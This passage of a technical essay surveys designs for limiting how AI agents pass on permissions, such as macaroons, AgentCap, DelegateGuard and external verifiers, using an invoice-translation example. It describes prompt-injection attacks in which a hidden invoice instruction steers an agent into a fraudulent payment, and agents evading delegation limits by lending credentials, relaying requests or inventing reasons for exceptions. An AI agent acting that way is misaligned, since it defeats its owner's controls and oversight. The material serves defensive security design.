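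The objection is sound if the delegator may choose any recipient. Later researchers looked for ways to separate managing permissions from using them. *Using Authority Certificates to Create Management Structures* (Sadighi Firozabadi, Sergot and Bandmann, 2001) uses certificates to establish who manages whom. *Constrained Delegation* (Bandmann, Dam and Sadighi Firozabadi, 2002) observes that existing accounts of delegation made it hard to distinguish managing resources from accessing them. Its model constrains the shapes a delegation chain can take. The hospital could, for instance, require every chain for patient files to end with a registered doctor. The administrator's second account would not qualify, although a cooperative doctor could still pass on what the files contained.

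Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software on clusters of computers, separates the two. It groups permissions into roles, and a role binding gives a role to a person, a group or a program. Anyone who may create role bindings could therefore try to take over the cluster by giving themselves its most powerful role.

Kubernetes blocks this with two checks. Users may create a role binding only if they already hold every permission in the role, in the same part of the cluster. They may create or change a role only if they already hold every permission it will contain. These checks enforce attenuation, but an administrator can make exceptions. The "bind" permission lets its holder assign a particular role without having that role's permissions, and the "escalate" permission lets its holder add permissions to a role without having them.

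Suppose a company wants Maria to decide who works in her team's namespace, a separate section of the cluster. An administrator lets her create role bindings there and gives her "bind" for two built-in roles, "view" and "edit". Maria can now let a colleague view the team's programs even though she cannot view them herself. She still cannot assign more powerful roles, or any role in another team's namespace. An engineer who holds the "view" role but may not create role bindings can view the programs but cannot let others view them.

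These checks do not prevent Maria from assigning the "view" role to herself, the weakness that Ellison et al. identified. "Bind" restricts the role and, in her case, the namespace, but not the recipient. A role binding also has no expiry date. Whether the recipient can grant permissions in turn depends on the role they receive. The built-in "admin" role includes permission to create role bindings in the namespace, but "edit" does not. "Escalate" is more dangerous, because someone who can edit a role they hold can use it to add any permission to that role. To restrict Maria's choice of recipients, a company would need a further check.

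AI agents might benefit from the same separation. If a second agent decided who could read the invoices but could not open them itself, a hidden instruction in an invoice would not reach that agent directly. The instruction could still influence A, which could then send the second agent a misleading request.

### Who sets the limit in designs for AI agents

Four designs from 2026 limit how AI agents pass on permissions. They differ in how much they leave to the owner and how much to whoever starts or extends the delegation chain.

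Mandato puts a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. The checkpoint forwards a request only if a signed document, the mandate, allows it. The party the agent acts for, here the firm, signs the mandate and sets a delegation policy in it, which determines whether the agent may issue sub-mandates to other agents, how deep the chain may go and how the sub-mandates must narrow.

A sub-mandate may not cover anything the original does not, and it may not last longer. It must keep all the original conditions, though it may add others. For example, if A's mandate requires a human to confirm an action, the sub-mandate A gives B must require this too.

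As Racioppi describes it, the delegation policy has no field for eligible recipients, so a firm that allowed sub-mandates would leave A to choose B. The design also does not yet specify what happens when an agent holds mandates from several organisations, as B might if its own operator gave it one. Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi presents a plan for testing it but no results.

The owner has more say in a design for dataspaces, which are systems for sharing data between organisations under negotiated agreements. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, let the owner of the data set a ceiling on what an agent may pass to sub-agents. Their example is a certificate of origin, a trade document that shows where goods come from. They sort the information in it into three classes:

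- public trade facts, such as the country of origin and the code for the type of goods;
- commercial quantities, such as weight and declared value;
- identities, such as the exporter and the consignee, who receives the goods.

An agent that handles customs clearance may read the trade facts and the quantities, but it may grant its sub-agents access only to the trade facts, and only for customs clearance. The sub-agents may not make grants of their own, and they inherit the main agent's duties, such as recording where data came from.

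Lee and Lee work through two requests. In the first, a sub-agent has to check the code for the goods. It needs only that code and the country of origin, so the ceiling permits the grant. In the second, a sub-agent has to look up whether the consignee poses a risk. This requires the consignee's identity, so the system would refuse the grant.

Many token schemes let the holder alone decide how to narrow a permission, because the holder knows how it will divide its work. Lee and Lee argue that the owner can set a useful ceiling without knowing this, by deciding which information sub-agents may see, what they may do with it, for what purpose, and how many steps the chain may have. Their suggested default is strict and allows access to public trade facts for one fixed purpose and one step. The owner could relax it in a particular agreement. They have not tested the ceiling, so it is unclear how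 often a strict one would stop useful work.

The ceiling also does not stop the main agent from copying what it has read into a sub-agent's instructions. A could paste an invoice into a message to B without making a grant, and the firm's record would have no proposal to check. Griffiths and Wade set aside a similar problem in 1976 by assuming that authorised users would not copy data into tables that others could read.

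*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a protocol in which a token grows by one signed block with each grant. The first block, from the person or system that starts the chain, sets the permissions, a budget, an expiry time and a depth limit, which is three by default. Each delegator then adds a block that may narrow these terms but not widen them. In one example, two grants reduce the budget from $5.00 to $0.50 and then to $0.10.

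Every grant must also include its purpose. When Prakash made 100 attempts to exceed a depth limit and another 100 to leave the purpose blank, AIP rejected them all. Ordinary signed tokens, which have no rules about either, stopped none of them. But AIP only requires the purpose to contain some text, so A could write "translation" on a grant to an agent that did not intend to translate anything.

AIP gives control to whoever signs the first block, who need not be the owner. If the firm signs it, neither A nor B can raise the depth limit. If A starts the chain in its own name, A sets the limit. An optional rule requires every delegator to belong to a trusted domain, such as the firm's own systems. If B is outside that domain, it can use a token from A but not extend it to C.

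*Overlaying Governance* leaves most of the limits to the user who delegates. In its main example, Bob may view a folder, so he may also share this access with an agent without a separate permission to delegate. The organisation keeps some control because the agent must also have an active session in the part of the organisation the folder belongs to.

The framework also includes temporal delegation, which expires, and group delegation, which requires approval from several parties, such as two of three managers. Group delegation is probably the closest any of the four designs comes to requiring a verifier for a grant. But the framework only sketches group approval and depth limits, and its core model includes neither.

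| Design | Who sets the limit on granting | Depth limit | Restriction on recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandato | The party that signs the mandate, here the firm | Set in each mandate | None in the delegation policy |
| Ceiling of Lee and Lee | The owner of the data | One by default | Fixed purpose and a signed link to the main agent |
| AIP | Whoever starts the chain | Three by default | Statement of purpose; other rules optional |
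| *Overlaying Governance* | Mostly the user who delegates | Optional | Active session in the right part of the organisation |

The owner's ceiling has the clearest advantage for A's invoices. The firm bears most of the harm from a leak and can decide in advance what must never leave its systems. A knows more about the task and can still grant less than the ceiling allows. AIP could achieve much the same if the firm always signed the first block. Neither AIP nor Mandato could represent the hospital administrator's case, though, because both forbid a delegator from passing on more than it holds.

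Whoever sets the limit must also control the terms it is written in. Lee and Lee argue that an agent may draft a policy but that a human should approve it before it takes effect. Otherwise an agent could write the rules that bind it. They tested 90 changes to their agreement for trade documents, each against 344,512 requests. Six of the changes altered only how the system classified a piece of information, not the policy's wording. All six changed who could do what, but a program that checked the policy text for risky changes passed every one.

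Moving the consignee's name from "identities" to "public trade facts" has this effect. The sub-agent that looks up the consignee would then get its access, and to a busy reviewer the change might look like correcting a label. The firm could make the same mistake with A. If A may grant access only to "approved translators" but can add names to that list, A still chooses who gets access.

### Five grants under the firm's rule

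Suppose the firm adopts this meta-permission for A:

| Field | The firm's rule |
|---|---|
| Delegator | A, in the version that the firm tested |
| Permission | Reading invoices |
| Eligible recipients | The firm's own agents, and outside agents whose operators have signed its confidentiality terms |
| Required narrowing | At most 250 invoices |
| Duration | At most two hours |
| Depth limit | Two |
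| Onward granting | Only by the firm's own agents |
| Verifier | Required for every outside agent |

The operators of B and C have signed the confidentiality terms. The operator of D, another translation agent, has not. The rule then gives these results:

| Proposed grant | Result | Deciding field |
|---|---|---|
| A lets B make payments of up to $50 | Refused | Permission |
| A lets D read two invoices for five minutes | Refused | Eligible recipients |
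| A lets B read all 10,000 invoices for one hour | Refused | Required narrowing |
| A lets B read the 200 Hungarian invoices for one hour | Waits for approval | Verifier |
| B lets C read 50 of those invoices for 20 minutes | Refused | Onward granting |

Attenuation alone would have allowed all five. A may pay up to $5,000, so permission for B to pay up to $50 is much narrower than A's own. The rule forbids A from granting it because the firm does not want A to share any power to pay.

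The proposed grant to D would expose the fewest invoices, and D might be the best translator of the three. The firm could add an exception for small samples, but it would have to decide which invoices are harmless enough to show to an agent whose operator has made no promises.

The grant from B to C is within the depth limit and fails only because B is an outside agent. The 50 scans can still be read if B returns them to A and A proposes its own grant to C. This takes longer, but it lets the verifier consider C before C sees anything.

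None of this establishes that B is a good choice. If forty translation agents have operators that signed the terms, A could propose the same one-hour grant to any of them, and the first seven fields would apply equally to all of them. Racioppi acknowledges this limit in Mandato, which "bounds authority, not competence". The firm could shorten the list to a single translator, but somebody at the firm would have to choose it, and would need the evidence about skill, honesty and security that A lacked. A signed confidentiality agreement provides little of that evidence, because a careless operator can sign one in good faith and a dishonest operator can sign one to get the invoices.

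## How limits on granting are enforced along a chain

The firm's rule for A has no effect until software refuses a request because of it. The software can refuse when an agent proposes a grant, or later, when the recipient tries to use the permission. Many designs do the latter by writing the limits into the token, which the server that stores the invoices reads each time an agent presents the token. The server then has to check that no agent along the chain has loosened the limits.

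Suppose the firm relaxes its rule and lets B make one grant, to a sub-agent that is good at reading poor scans. The firm lets A read all 10,000 invoices. A lets B read the 200 Hungarian ones until 15:00, and B lets its sub-agent read 50 of those until 14:30.

### A restriction that later holders cannot remove

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes tokens designed for this kind of sharing. Each token contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a short code that protects the list. The server can check a first-party caveat by itself because the caveat concerns information the server has, such as the time or the invoice requested. A third-party caveat requires proof from another service.

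The code comes from a keyed hash function, HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short string. Anyone with the key can compute the string, but nobody can work back from the string to the key. The server starts with a secret key K, which it never shares, and a random identifier n. From these it computes a first code, s0 = HMAC(K, n). Each caveat then produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

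| Holder | Caveat added to this holder's macaroon | Code the holder receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read only | s1 = HMAC(s0, caveat) |
| B | Only the 200 Hungarian invoices, before 15:00 | s2 = HMAC(s1, caveat) |
| B's sub-agent | Only the 50 poor scans, before 14:30 | s3 = HMAC(s2, caveat) |

Each holder gets the identifier and all the caveats so far, but only the latest code. A can make B's macaroon without contacting the server, because A has s1 and needs nothing else to compute s2.

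When the sub-agent asks for an invoice, it sends its macaroon with the request. The server starts from K, recomputes the codes in order and compares the last one with the code in the macaroon. If they match, nobody has altered the list. The server then checks the request against every caveat. The request must be to read an invoice that is among both the 200 and the 50, and it must arrive before 14:30.

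Suppose the sub-agent deletes the last caveat to access all 200 invoices. The server would then require s2, but the sub-agent has only s3 and cannot compute s2 from it. Adding a looser caveat, such as "before 17:00", would not help either, because every caveat on the list must hold.

The sub-agent can therefore never get more than B had. But B could hand over its own macaroon unchanged, and the server would accept it, because a macaroon normally works for whoever holds it. A could prevent this with a caveat that accepts requests only from B's network address, but A would have to think of adding it. First-party caveats enforce attenuation very well, but they do not by themselves count grants or check who receives them.

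Birgisson and colleagues compare three ways for A to give B limited access. A could relay B's requests to the server, ask the server to issue a new and narrower token, or derive one from its own macaroon. They favour the last because it avoids delay and extra work for the server. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for teams of agents, uses macaroons for similar reasons. In its example, a coordinating agent restricts its macaroon to the company's projects before giving it to a manager agent, which restricts it to reading before giving it to a database agent. The coordinating and manager agents can do this without a network connection, whereas OAuth Token Exchange, a web standard for swapping one token for another, would need a network request for each grant.

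That request might be worth the delay for the firm, because the firm could then refuse D, whose operator has not signed the confidentiality terms, before D holds any permissions. The firm could also make B wait until a verifier had approved the grant. If A can derive tokens offline, the firm may learn about a grant only when the recipient presents its token.

Another drawback of macaroons is that only a party with K can check them, so B cannot tell whether A's macaroon is genuine until it tries to use it. Biscuit, a similar token, avoids this problem by using public-key signatures, which others can check without a secret. *Vouchsafe* (2026), a design for establishing trust without a network connection, describes a Biscuit as a sequence of signed blocks that carry facts, rules and checks.

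The DeepMind proposal sketches a Delegation Capability Token based on macaroons or Biscuits. The delegator would wrap its credentials for a service in caveats. In the example, the recipient could use a Google Drive server, but only to read from one project's folder. Each later holder could add further restrictions.

The sketch does not specify who would unwrap the credentials. Either the Drive server would have to interpret the caveats, or a gateway would have to hold the real credentials and check the caveats first. The proposal also suggests that an attempt to exceed the restrictions would invalidate the token, whereas a server that uses macaroons can just refuse the request. Under the stricter rule, B might lose its access by mistyping one invoice number. The sketch covers attenuation but has no condition on who may receive the token, so some other mechanism would have to enforce the meta-permission.

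### Checking signatures from the last link back

The firm can control more if every grant names the agents involved. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system with a gateway between agents and their tools, and a policy engine that issues signed tokens to agents. Each token names one agent, one action, one resource, a declared purpose, a session, an expiry time and a number of calls. To delegate, an agent signs a further token, which also names the delegator, the recipient and the parent token, and limits how many more steps the chain may have.

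If all the agents in the invoice example used AgentCap, the gateway would check the sub-agent's request by working backwards:

1. It checks B's signature on the sub-agent's token, confirms that this token is no broader than B's, and makes sure that nobody has withdrawn it.
2. It does the same for B's token, which A signed.
3. It checks the policy engine's signature on A's token.

The gateway refuses the request if any check fails. It repeats the checks for every request because somebody may have withdrawn A's token since the last check. It also confirms that the agent presenting the token is the one the token names, so the sub-agent could not use B's token.

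An AgentCap policy can also restrict recipients. In the banking example, one rule, a simple meta-permission, lets supervisor agents delegate to worker agents, with a maximum depth of three. But delegation works only within a single session, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave secure delegation between separately administered agents to future work. AgentCap could therefore govern what A passes to the firm's own agents, but it does not yet cover a grant to B.

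### What a delegator can narrow

Designs that enforce attenuation can still disagree about what a delegator may narrow. AgentCap's rule compares a new token with its parent. The action a and the resource r must stay the same. The call budget b and the expiry time e may stay the same or shrink, and the remaining depth d must fall:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

If A's token covers "invoices", so does every token that descends from it. A could limit B to 200 calls within an hour, but B could use them to read any 200 of the 10,000 invoices. To confine B to the Hungarian invoices, the firm would have to define them as a separate resource in its policy, and A would have to obtain a token for that resource before delegating. This is awkward for an agent that divides up its work as it goes, but it prevents A from choosing the wrong invoices.

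Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, let the delegator narrow the data itself. A grant in their system contains a purpose p, a set of data labels L, a set of operations O, a set of destinations S and a remaining depth d. A new grant must satisfy

p′ within p, L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S and d′ < d.

Purposes form a simple hierarchy, so "invoices/translate" falls within "invoices". In Tran-Truong and colleagues' example, an assistant summarises a confidential contract and asks another agent to format the summary. The assistant may read, transform and send the text, delegate work, and send results to the user or to internal systems. It allows the formatter only to transform the text and send it to the user. If the assistant tried to add an external web address to the formatter's destinations, DelegateGuard would refuse the grant before the formatter started work.

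DelegateGuard keeps its grants in a table rather than in signed tokens. A program outside the language models, called a reference monitor, manages the table. Agents must go through the monitor to send data, write to shared memory or delegate. The monitor looks up the agent's grant and checks that every earlier grant in the chain is still active.

| Limit that A wants to put on B | AgentCap | DelegateGuard |
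|---|---|---|
| Only the 200 Hungarian invoices | Only if the firm has defined them as a resource | Yes, if they have their own label |
| At most 200 reads | Yes | No |
| Access for one hour | Yes | Not in the prototype |
| Translations may go only to A | No such field | Yes, as long as B's messages pass through the monitor |
| The chain may go only one step beyond B | Yes | Yes |

The firm wants B to use the invoices only for translation, and the limit on destinations comes closest to ensuring that. But the monitor controls only what passes through it. Tran-Truong and colleagues say that a deployment must also stop agents from opening their own network connections. The firm could do that if it ran B on its own machines, but if B runs on its operator's servers, DelegateGuard would not stop the operator from copying the invoices there.

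### Writing the policy and watching the agents

All these checks enforce the policy as written, even if it is a bad one. AgentCap's policy analyser looks for mistakes before the policy takes effect. It works out which permissions an agent could hold at the same time and whether any combination would let the agent read sensitive data and send it outside. It also looks for jobs that the policy makes impossible.

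Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried the analyser on a customer-service policy with eight permissions. It found that six of the 28 possible pairs were forbidden and that there was no route for sending sensitive data outside. It also found that no agent could delete a customer, because the rule on prerequisite permissions conflicted with the rule on which permissions an agent could not combine. Such an analysis could show the firm that an agent with access to the invoices could also email outsiders.

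AgentCap also keeps a trust score t between 0 and 1 for each agent, starting at 0.8 by default. A normal outcome raises the score slightly, to t + 0.01(1 − t), while an anomaly multiplies it by 0.7. Three anomalies in a row reduce the default score to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274. The agent loses permission to write after the second and all its permissions after the third. After just one anomaly, an agent would need 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8.

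Requests that the policy refuses count as anomalies, so an agent that keeps probing for gaps soon loses its access. An honest agent could lose it too if an overly strict rule keeps refusing its requests. A translator that stayed within its permissions but secretly sold what it read would earn a higher score with every job.

AgentCap has one check that directly addresses the confused deputy. The policy can require that a sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, have support from a trusted source, such as the user's instructions. If the recipient's name appears only in a document the agent has read, the gateway refuses the payment. This could block the $4,900 payment to a new account that A would make if it followed the hidden instruction. But A normally learns a supplier's account number from the invoice, so the firm would need a trusted register of suppliers' accounts for genuine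 payments to go through.

### How well the limits held

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, with and without AgentCap, on two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. AgentDojo contains 949 attacks on agents that handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. InjecAgent contains 1,054 attacks that try to cause direct harm or steal data.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with |
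|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% and 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% and 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% and 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% and 65.4% |

The gateway greatly improved security, but it had a noticeable drawback on InjecAgent. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o only tried to make the model write something, which a tool gateway does not control. Others exploited details the policy left unprotected. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies themselves from the tool and task descriptions and finalized them before the test. A busy firm might write worse policies. The researchers also ran each condition only once.

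How a policy is created can matter as much as the gateway. Progent, an earlier system, has the model generate a policy for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent completed 59.6% of user tasks under attack, compared with AgentCap's 74.9%. Progent's policies often allowed only the values the model had expected to need, so they blocked legitimate calls that used other values.

These benchmarks mainly test how an agent uses tools and provide little evidence about delegation. The evidence about delegation comes from separate, scripted scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. These results are encouraging, but they mostly confirm that the program follows its own rule.

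Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their main test. They built 45 attacks from five kinds of office work. Each attack involved sending data to a forbidden destination, widening a grant, or using a permission after its withdrawal. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 and allowed all 45 of the matching legitimate actions, as any correct implementation of its rule would. The test did show why a check outside the model is useful. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, attempted the attacker's intended action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, respectively.

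In a harder test, Qwen agents could exchange messages and retry after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked jobs without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent's legitimate job was to post a comment that outsiders could see, and a compromised agent could put the secret in that comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor can prevent this if it ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends. Such a monitor can't distinguish a harmless message from one containing a secret when both have the same sender, purpose, labels and destination.

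The researchers also compared DelegateGuard with a program that blocked any message containing the secret. That program stopped every leak in 26 attacks, but it also blocked four of five legitimate actions, because the agents' work involved sending confidential text to people entitled to it. With a fixed list of allowed destinations, secrets leaked in three of the 26 attacks, the same number as with DelegateGuard. DelegateGuard did better in ten other cases, which it blocked and the list allowed. In five of these, an agent acted after the user had cancelled the task. In the other five, an agent sent the wrong data to an approved destination.

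The security of the chain depends heavily on the first grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address to it, as a careless administrator might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The monitor was working correctly, since each later grant was no broader than the one before. If the firm gives A too much permission to begin with, the extra permission can still be passed all the way down the chain, even with perfect attenuation.

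In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined what common agent software does if developers add no controls of their own. They looked at LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents, and at the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents, so they have an interest in finding a gap in the software's controls.

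Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification of MCP. By default, the three frameworks did nothing to confine an agent to its task. MCP provided partial protection because its tokens are short-lived and work for only one server, but its rules do not require a delegator to narrow a permission. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system. Developers can add one, so the finding concerns defaults rather than what careful firms run.

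They then built a broker, a program that issues a new token for every grant and checks every tool call. Each token is narrower than the last and works only for the program that received it. They simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker took over a sub-agent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 without the broker and an average of 1.5 with it.

The contrast follows largely from the set-up, which gave every sub-agent a credential for everything in the unprotected version and limited it to its assigned task in the protected one. The average of 1.5 therefore reflects how small the simulated tasks were. As Dantuluri and Sundi point out, the more useful result is that the number stays the same however large the environment grows. They used no live language model and have not released the code.

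They also report that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks. It can do so when the attacker asks for something outside the agent's grant, but a check on scope alone would allow the $4,900 payment to a fraudster, because A has permission to make it.

Speed is not much of an obstacle for any of the three systems. AgentCap took about 150 microseconds to check a three-level chain, and the other two took a few microseconds per decision.

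All these tests measure confinement, which is whether a given recipient can exceed its grant. A system could pass every one of them even if A chose the worst translator available. The proof about code review shows why better confinement would not solve that problem. The firm has approved B as a destination. If B's operator is dishonest, the attacker can already see everything that arrives there, and the leak happens when A sends the invoices.

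### When a limit makes things worse

Karp argues that firm limits on delegation often reduce security. In his example, a holder may query and update a database but has reached the depth limit. The holder wants to run a program that it only half trusts and that only needs to query. Because the holder cannot pass on permission to query, it may be tempted to lend the program its own credential, which would also let the program make updates.

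B could be in the same position. If the firm set a depth limit of one, B could not give its sub-agent permission to read 50 invoices for half an hour. B might instead hand over its own token, which covers 200 invoices for an hour. The limit would then have increased the sub-agent's access, and the firm's records would show only B.

If lending is impossible, B can relay requests. When the sub-agent asks for a page, B fetches it and passes it on. This adds delay and keeps the sub-agent out of the records. Agents can also cooperate without any grant if one does the work itself and shares only the result.

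Karp also complains that an owner who sets these limits has to know how its partners organise their work. A depth limit of three might suit everyone today but fail when one partner adds a security check to its process. A list of permitted recipients might fail when a partner reorganises.

Technical measures can make lending harder. AgentCap refuses a token from any agent other than the one it names, and Dantuluri and Sundi's broker ties each token to the identity of one running program. The broker rejected a stolen token when another program presented it, but accepted it when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. B therefore needs to lend its identity along with its access. It can do so if it holds the secret key that proves its identity, but this is harder if the platform keeps the key out of B's reach.

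Relaying is harder to stop, because the requests come from B and B is entitled to make them. A gateway in front of the invoice server would not flag them. To catch the relay, the firm would have to monitor B's messages to its sub-agent and close every other route between them. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft that Karp edits for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, accept that only the most restrictive environments can prevent lending and relaying. The firm might build such an environment for its own agents, but it is unlikely to control B's operator that closely.

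A limit that B can evade by relaying still has some value. When B relays, the sub-agent sees only what B fetches for it, and B can fetch only the 200 invoices, and only until 15:00. If B lent the token, the sub-agent would have direct access to all 200. A gateway that blocks lending but not relaying would therefore remove the more dangerous workaround.

Karp also gives little weight to the owner's interests. The firm may have promised its suppliers that no unknown company would see their bank details, and it might reasonably prefer to leave 50 scans untranslated. B's operator could lose some business because of the refusal, but it has no claim to decide how widely the invoices are shared.

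Part of the trouble is that depth limits count giving a narrower permission to one's own program as a step, just like bringing in another company. The firm could let B make narrower tokens for programs that B's operator runs, and count only grants to other operators. This would solve Karp's database problem without letting B bring in C. But the firm would need proof of who runs each program, and the obvious source would be B's operator.

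Karp proposes stating a policy and letting people depart from it if they give a reason. An owner might write "please do not delegate" or list the conditions for delegating. The system would record each exception, so the owner could see where the policy was getting in the way. Bucci and colleagues describe a similar experimental system for companies' software, Voluntary Oblivious Compliance. It warned users when a delegation broke the company's policy and let them justify it, so they had less reason to share passwords.

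This could work well for people who know the rules, want to keep their jobs and can explain themselves to a colleague. It is less convincing for AI agents, and the draft that Karp edits explains why. Bucci and colleagues expect agents to ignore restrictions on what they delegate and to share credentials more readily than people do, because the threat of punishment is unlikely to affect them. An agent that evades a technical block would presumably also ignore a request, and one trying to finish its task can always produce a plausible reason for an exception.

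In the same draft, Karp also proposes an Agent Policy Enforcer, which suits agents better. It would be an ordinary program, not an AI model, that holds an agent's secrets and uses them on its behalf. The agent could not lend its credentials because it would never see them. In the extreme version, the agent could communicate with other agents and services only through the enforcer, which could block dangerous requests. That power is hard to reconcile with the advice never to block delegation unconditionally, unless the enforcer can also allow justified exceptions.

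Logged exceptions make most sense when the firm can undo the result. If A lets another of the firm's agents edit a draft report and the choice proves poor, somebody can read the log, restore the draft and adjust the policy. If B shows the Hungarian invoices to an unknown company, the firm can learn of the disclosure from the log but can no longer prevent it. For the invoices, the firm could let B request an exception and give its reasons, but withhold access until someone other than A or B approves it.

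## How an external verifier checks a proposed grant

The firm requires A to wait for approval before B can read the Hungarian invoices. The verifier could be a program the firm runs, an employee or an outside service. For the check to work, A must submit a proposal, the verifier must find facts for itself, and the invoice server must be able to enforce the verifier's answer.

### The proposal and the facts behind it

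A's proposal would contain:

- the recipient: B, identified by its public key, and the company that operates it;
- the permission: reading 200 invoices, listed by number;
- the purpose: translation from Hungarian into English;
- the duration: one hour;
- onward granting: none;
- the evidence: B's agent card, a certificate from a translation test, and a sample page that B translated.

The verifier should treat all of this as A's claims. A hidden instruction in an invoice may have directed A to B, in which case the stated purpose and the evidence would also suit the attacker. The verifier therefore gets what information it can from sources neither agent controls. The firm's policy records contain the current rule for A, and its contracts show whether B's operator has signed the confidentiality terms. The invoice server can show what A may read and which suppliers sent the 200 files. Whoever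 issued B's certificate can confirm it is still valid.

The verifier also sends B a fresh random number to sign. Only a program with B's secret key can produce the right signature, so an impostor would fail this check.

The verifier rarely needs to see the invoices. If it is an outside service, sending it 200 files would be the kind of disclosure it is meant to prevent. A list of file numbers, suppliers and the types of information in each file is usually enough.

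### Checks by rule and checks by judgement

Some checks have a definite answer that ordinary software can work out. Others require someone, or some model, to weigh evidence.

| Order | Check | How the verifier decides | Result for A's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are A and B the agents they claim to be? | Rule | Yes, both sign correctly |
| 2 | Does A hold this permission, and may it pass it on? | Rule | Yes, A may read invoices and grant reading |
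| 3 | Is B eligible? | Rule | Yes, its operator has signed the terms |
| 4 | Are the amount, duration and depth within the limits? | Rule | Yes, 200 invoices for one hour, with no onward grants |
| 5 | Does the task need this access? | Rule and judgement | Only in part |
| 6 | Is B competent, honest and secure enough for these data? | Judgement | Depends on the evidence |

The verifier applies the rules first because they take little compute and persuasion can't change their results. A proposal to use D would fail the third check, so nobody would have to read D's certificates. This order also protects a verifier that uses a language model, because the model never sees text from an agent that a rule has already excluded, such as D. Tomašev and colleagues list, among other threats, a recipient that uses prompt injection against the AI models that check its finished work. B writes its own agent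 card, so it could try the same attack on a model that reads the card before approving a grant.

Rules can also answer part of the fifth question. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a design in which whoever starts a session declares its objective, the resources and actions it should involve, and any resources it must never touch. Software outside the model compares each request with this declaration. To test the system, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so the result did not depend on whether the model fell for the attack. Checking requests against the declaration reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%. Across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks, the full system also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting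 and 13.9 in another.

The firm could declare that the translation job involves only invoices from Hungarian suppliers. Suppose A had mistaken Finnish for Hungarian, and the server's records show that 14 of the 200 invoices came from Finnish companies. A rule would detect that mistake, but not that a translator needs the descriptions of the goods and doesn't need the bank details at the bottom of the page, because that takes some understanding of what translators do.

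### Four possible answers

The verifier can approve the proposal, narrow it, refuse it or pass it to a human.

Here the verifier might narrow the grant to 186 invoices. A should have to accept the narrower grant before it takes effect, so that A can withdraw the proposal and find another translator if 186 invoices are too few.

If the verifier gives a reason when it refuses, A can correct a proposal that asked for too many invoices. But reasons also help an attacker who has taken control of A. Muruaga assumes an attacker who finds the limits of a permission by watching which requests fail. The verifier could tell A about mistakes in the proposal and record any doubts about B in a log that only the firm can read.

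If the verifier passes the proposal to a human, B gets no access in the meantime. B should also get none if the verifier crashes or cannot reach its records. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, another draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci observes that most systems carry on when they cannot complete a check. Bucci recommends refusing by default and allowing exceptions only where designers have justified them, such as for emergency access. A hospital might need such an exception, but the firm does not, because its translations can wait until morning.

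### Why an approval must fit one grant

If an approval named only B, A could attach it to a grant covering all 10,000 invoices or use it again next month. Bucci describes a deployed system with this kind of flaw. It signed the authorisation and the request as separate documents, and an attacker attached a different request to a valid authorisation. The fix was a single signature covering both.

The verifier should likewise sign one record that contains every term of the grant:

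approval = Sign(A, B, 186 invoice numbers, read, translation, 14:00 to 15:00, no onward grants, serial number).

If anyone changes a term, the signature no longer matches. The record identifies B by its public key because another agent could call itself B. It lists invoice numbers because a label such as "Hungarian invoices" might cover more files by the time B uses it. The serial number lets the server recognise an approval that was already used for another grant.

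The time matters because the verifier's findings go out of date. B's operator could replace B's model at 14:10 or sell the company in the spring. Programmers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw when something changes after a system checks it but before the system relies on it. Bucci argues that delegated authority has the same flaw when systems check it only at the start. A one-hour limit leaves less time for such changes but doesn't rule them out.

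These checks help only if the invoice server refuses requests that lack a valid approval. If the firm merely instructs A to consult the verifier, A may forget, or may follow a hidden instruction to skip the check. Muruaga likewise argues that telling a model to "always ask before deleting" is no substitute for a gate outside the model. The server is a good place for the gate because B has to get the files from it. Keeping the verifier separate from the server also helps an investigator determine later whether the verifier approved a bad grant or the server let an unapproved one through.

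### A condition that travels with the token

A macaroon is a token that can include a requirement for approval, written as a third-party caveat. Birgisson and colleagues call the proof that satisfies this caveat a discharge.

Suppose the invoice server puts such a caveat in A's macaroon, with the condition that the verifier has approved the holder. The server chooses a new secret key c for the caveat and encrypts it twice:

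- x contains c and the condition, encrypted so that only the verifier can read them;
- y contains only c, encrypted with the macaroon's current code s, so that the server can recover c later without having to store it.

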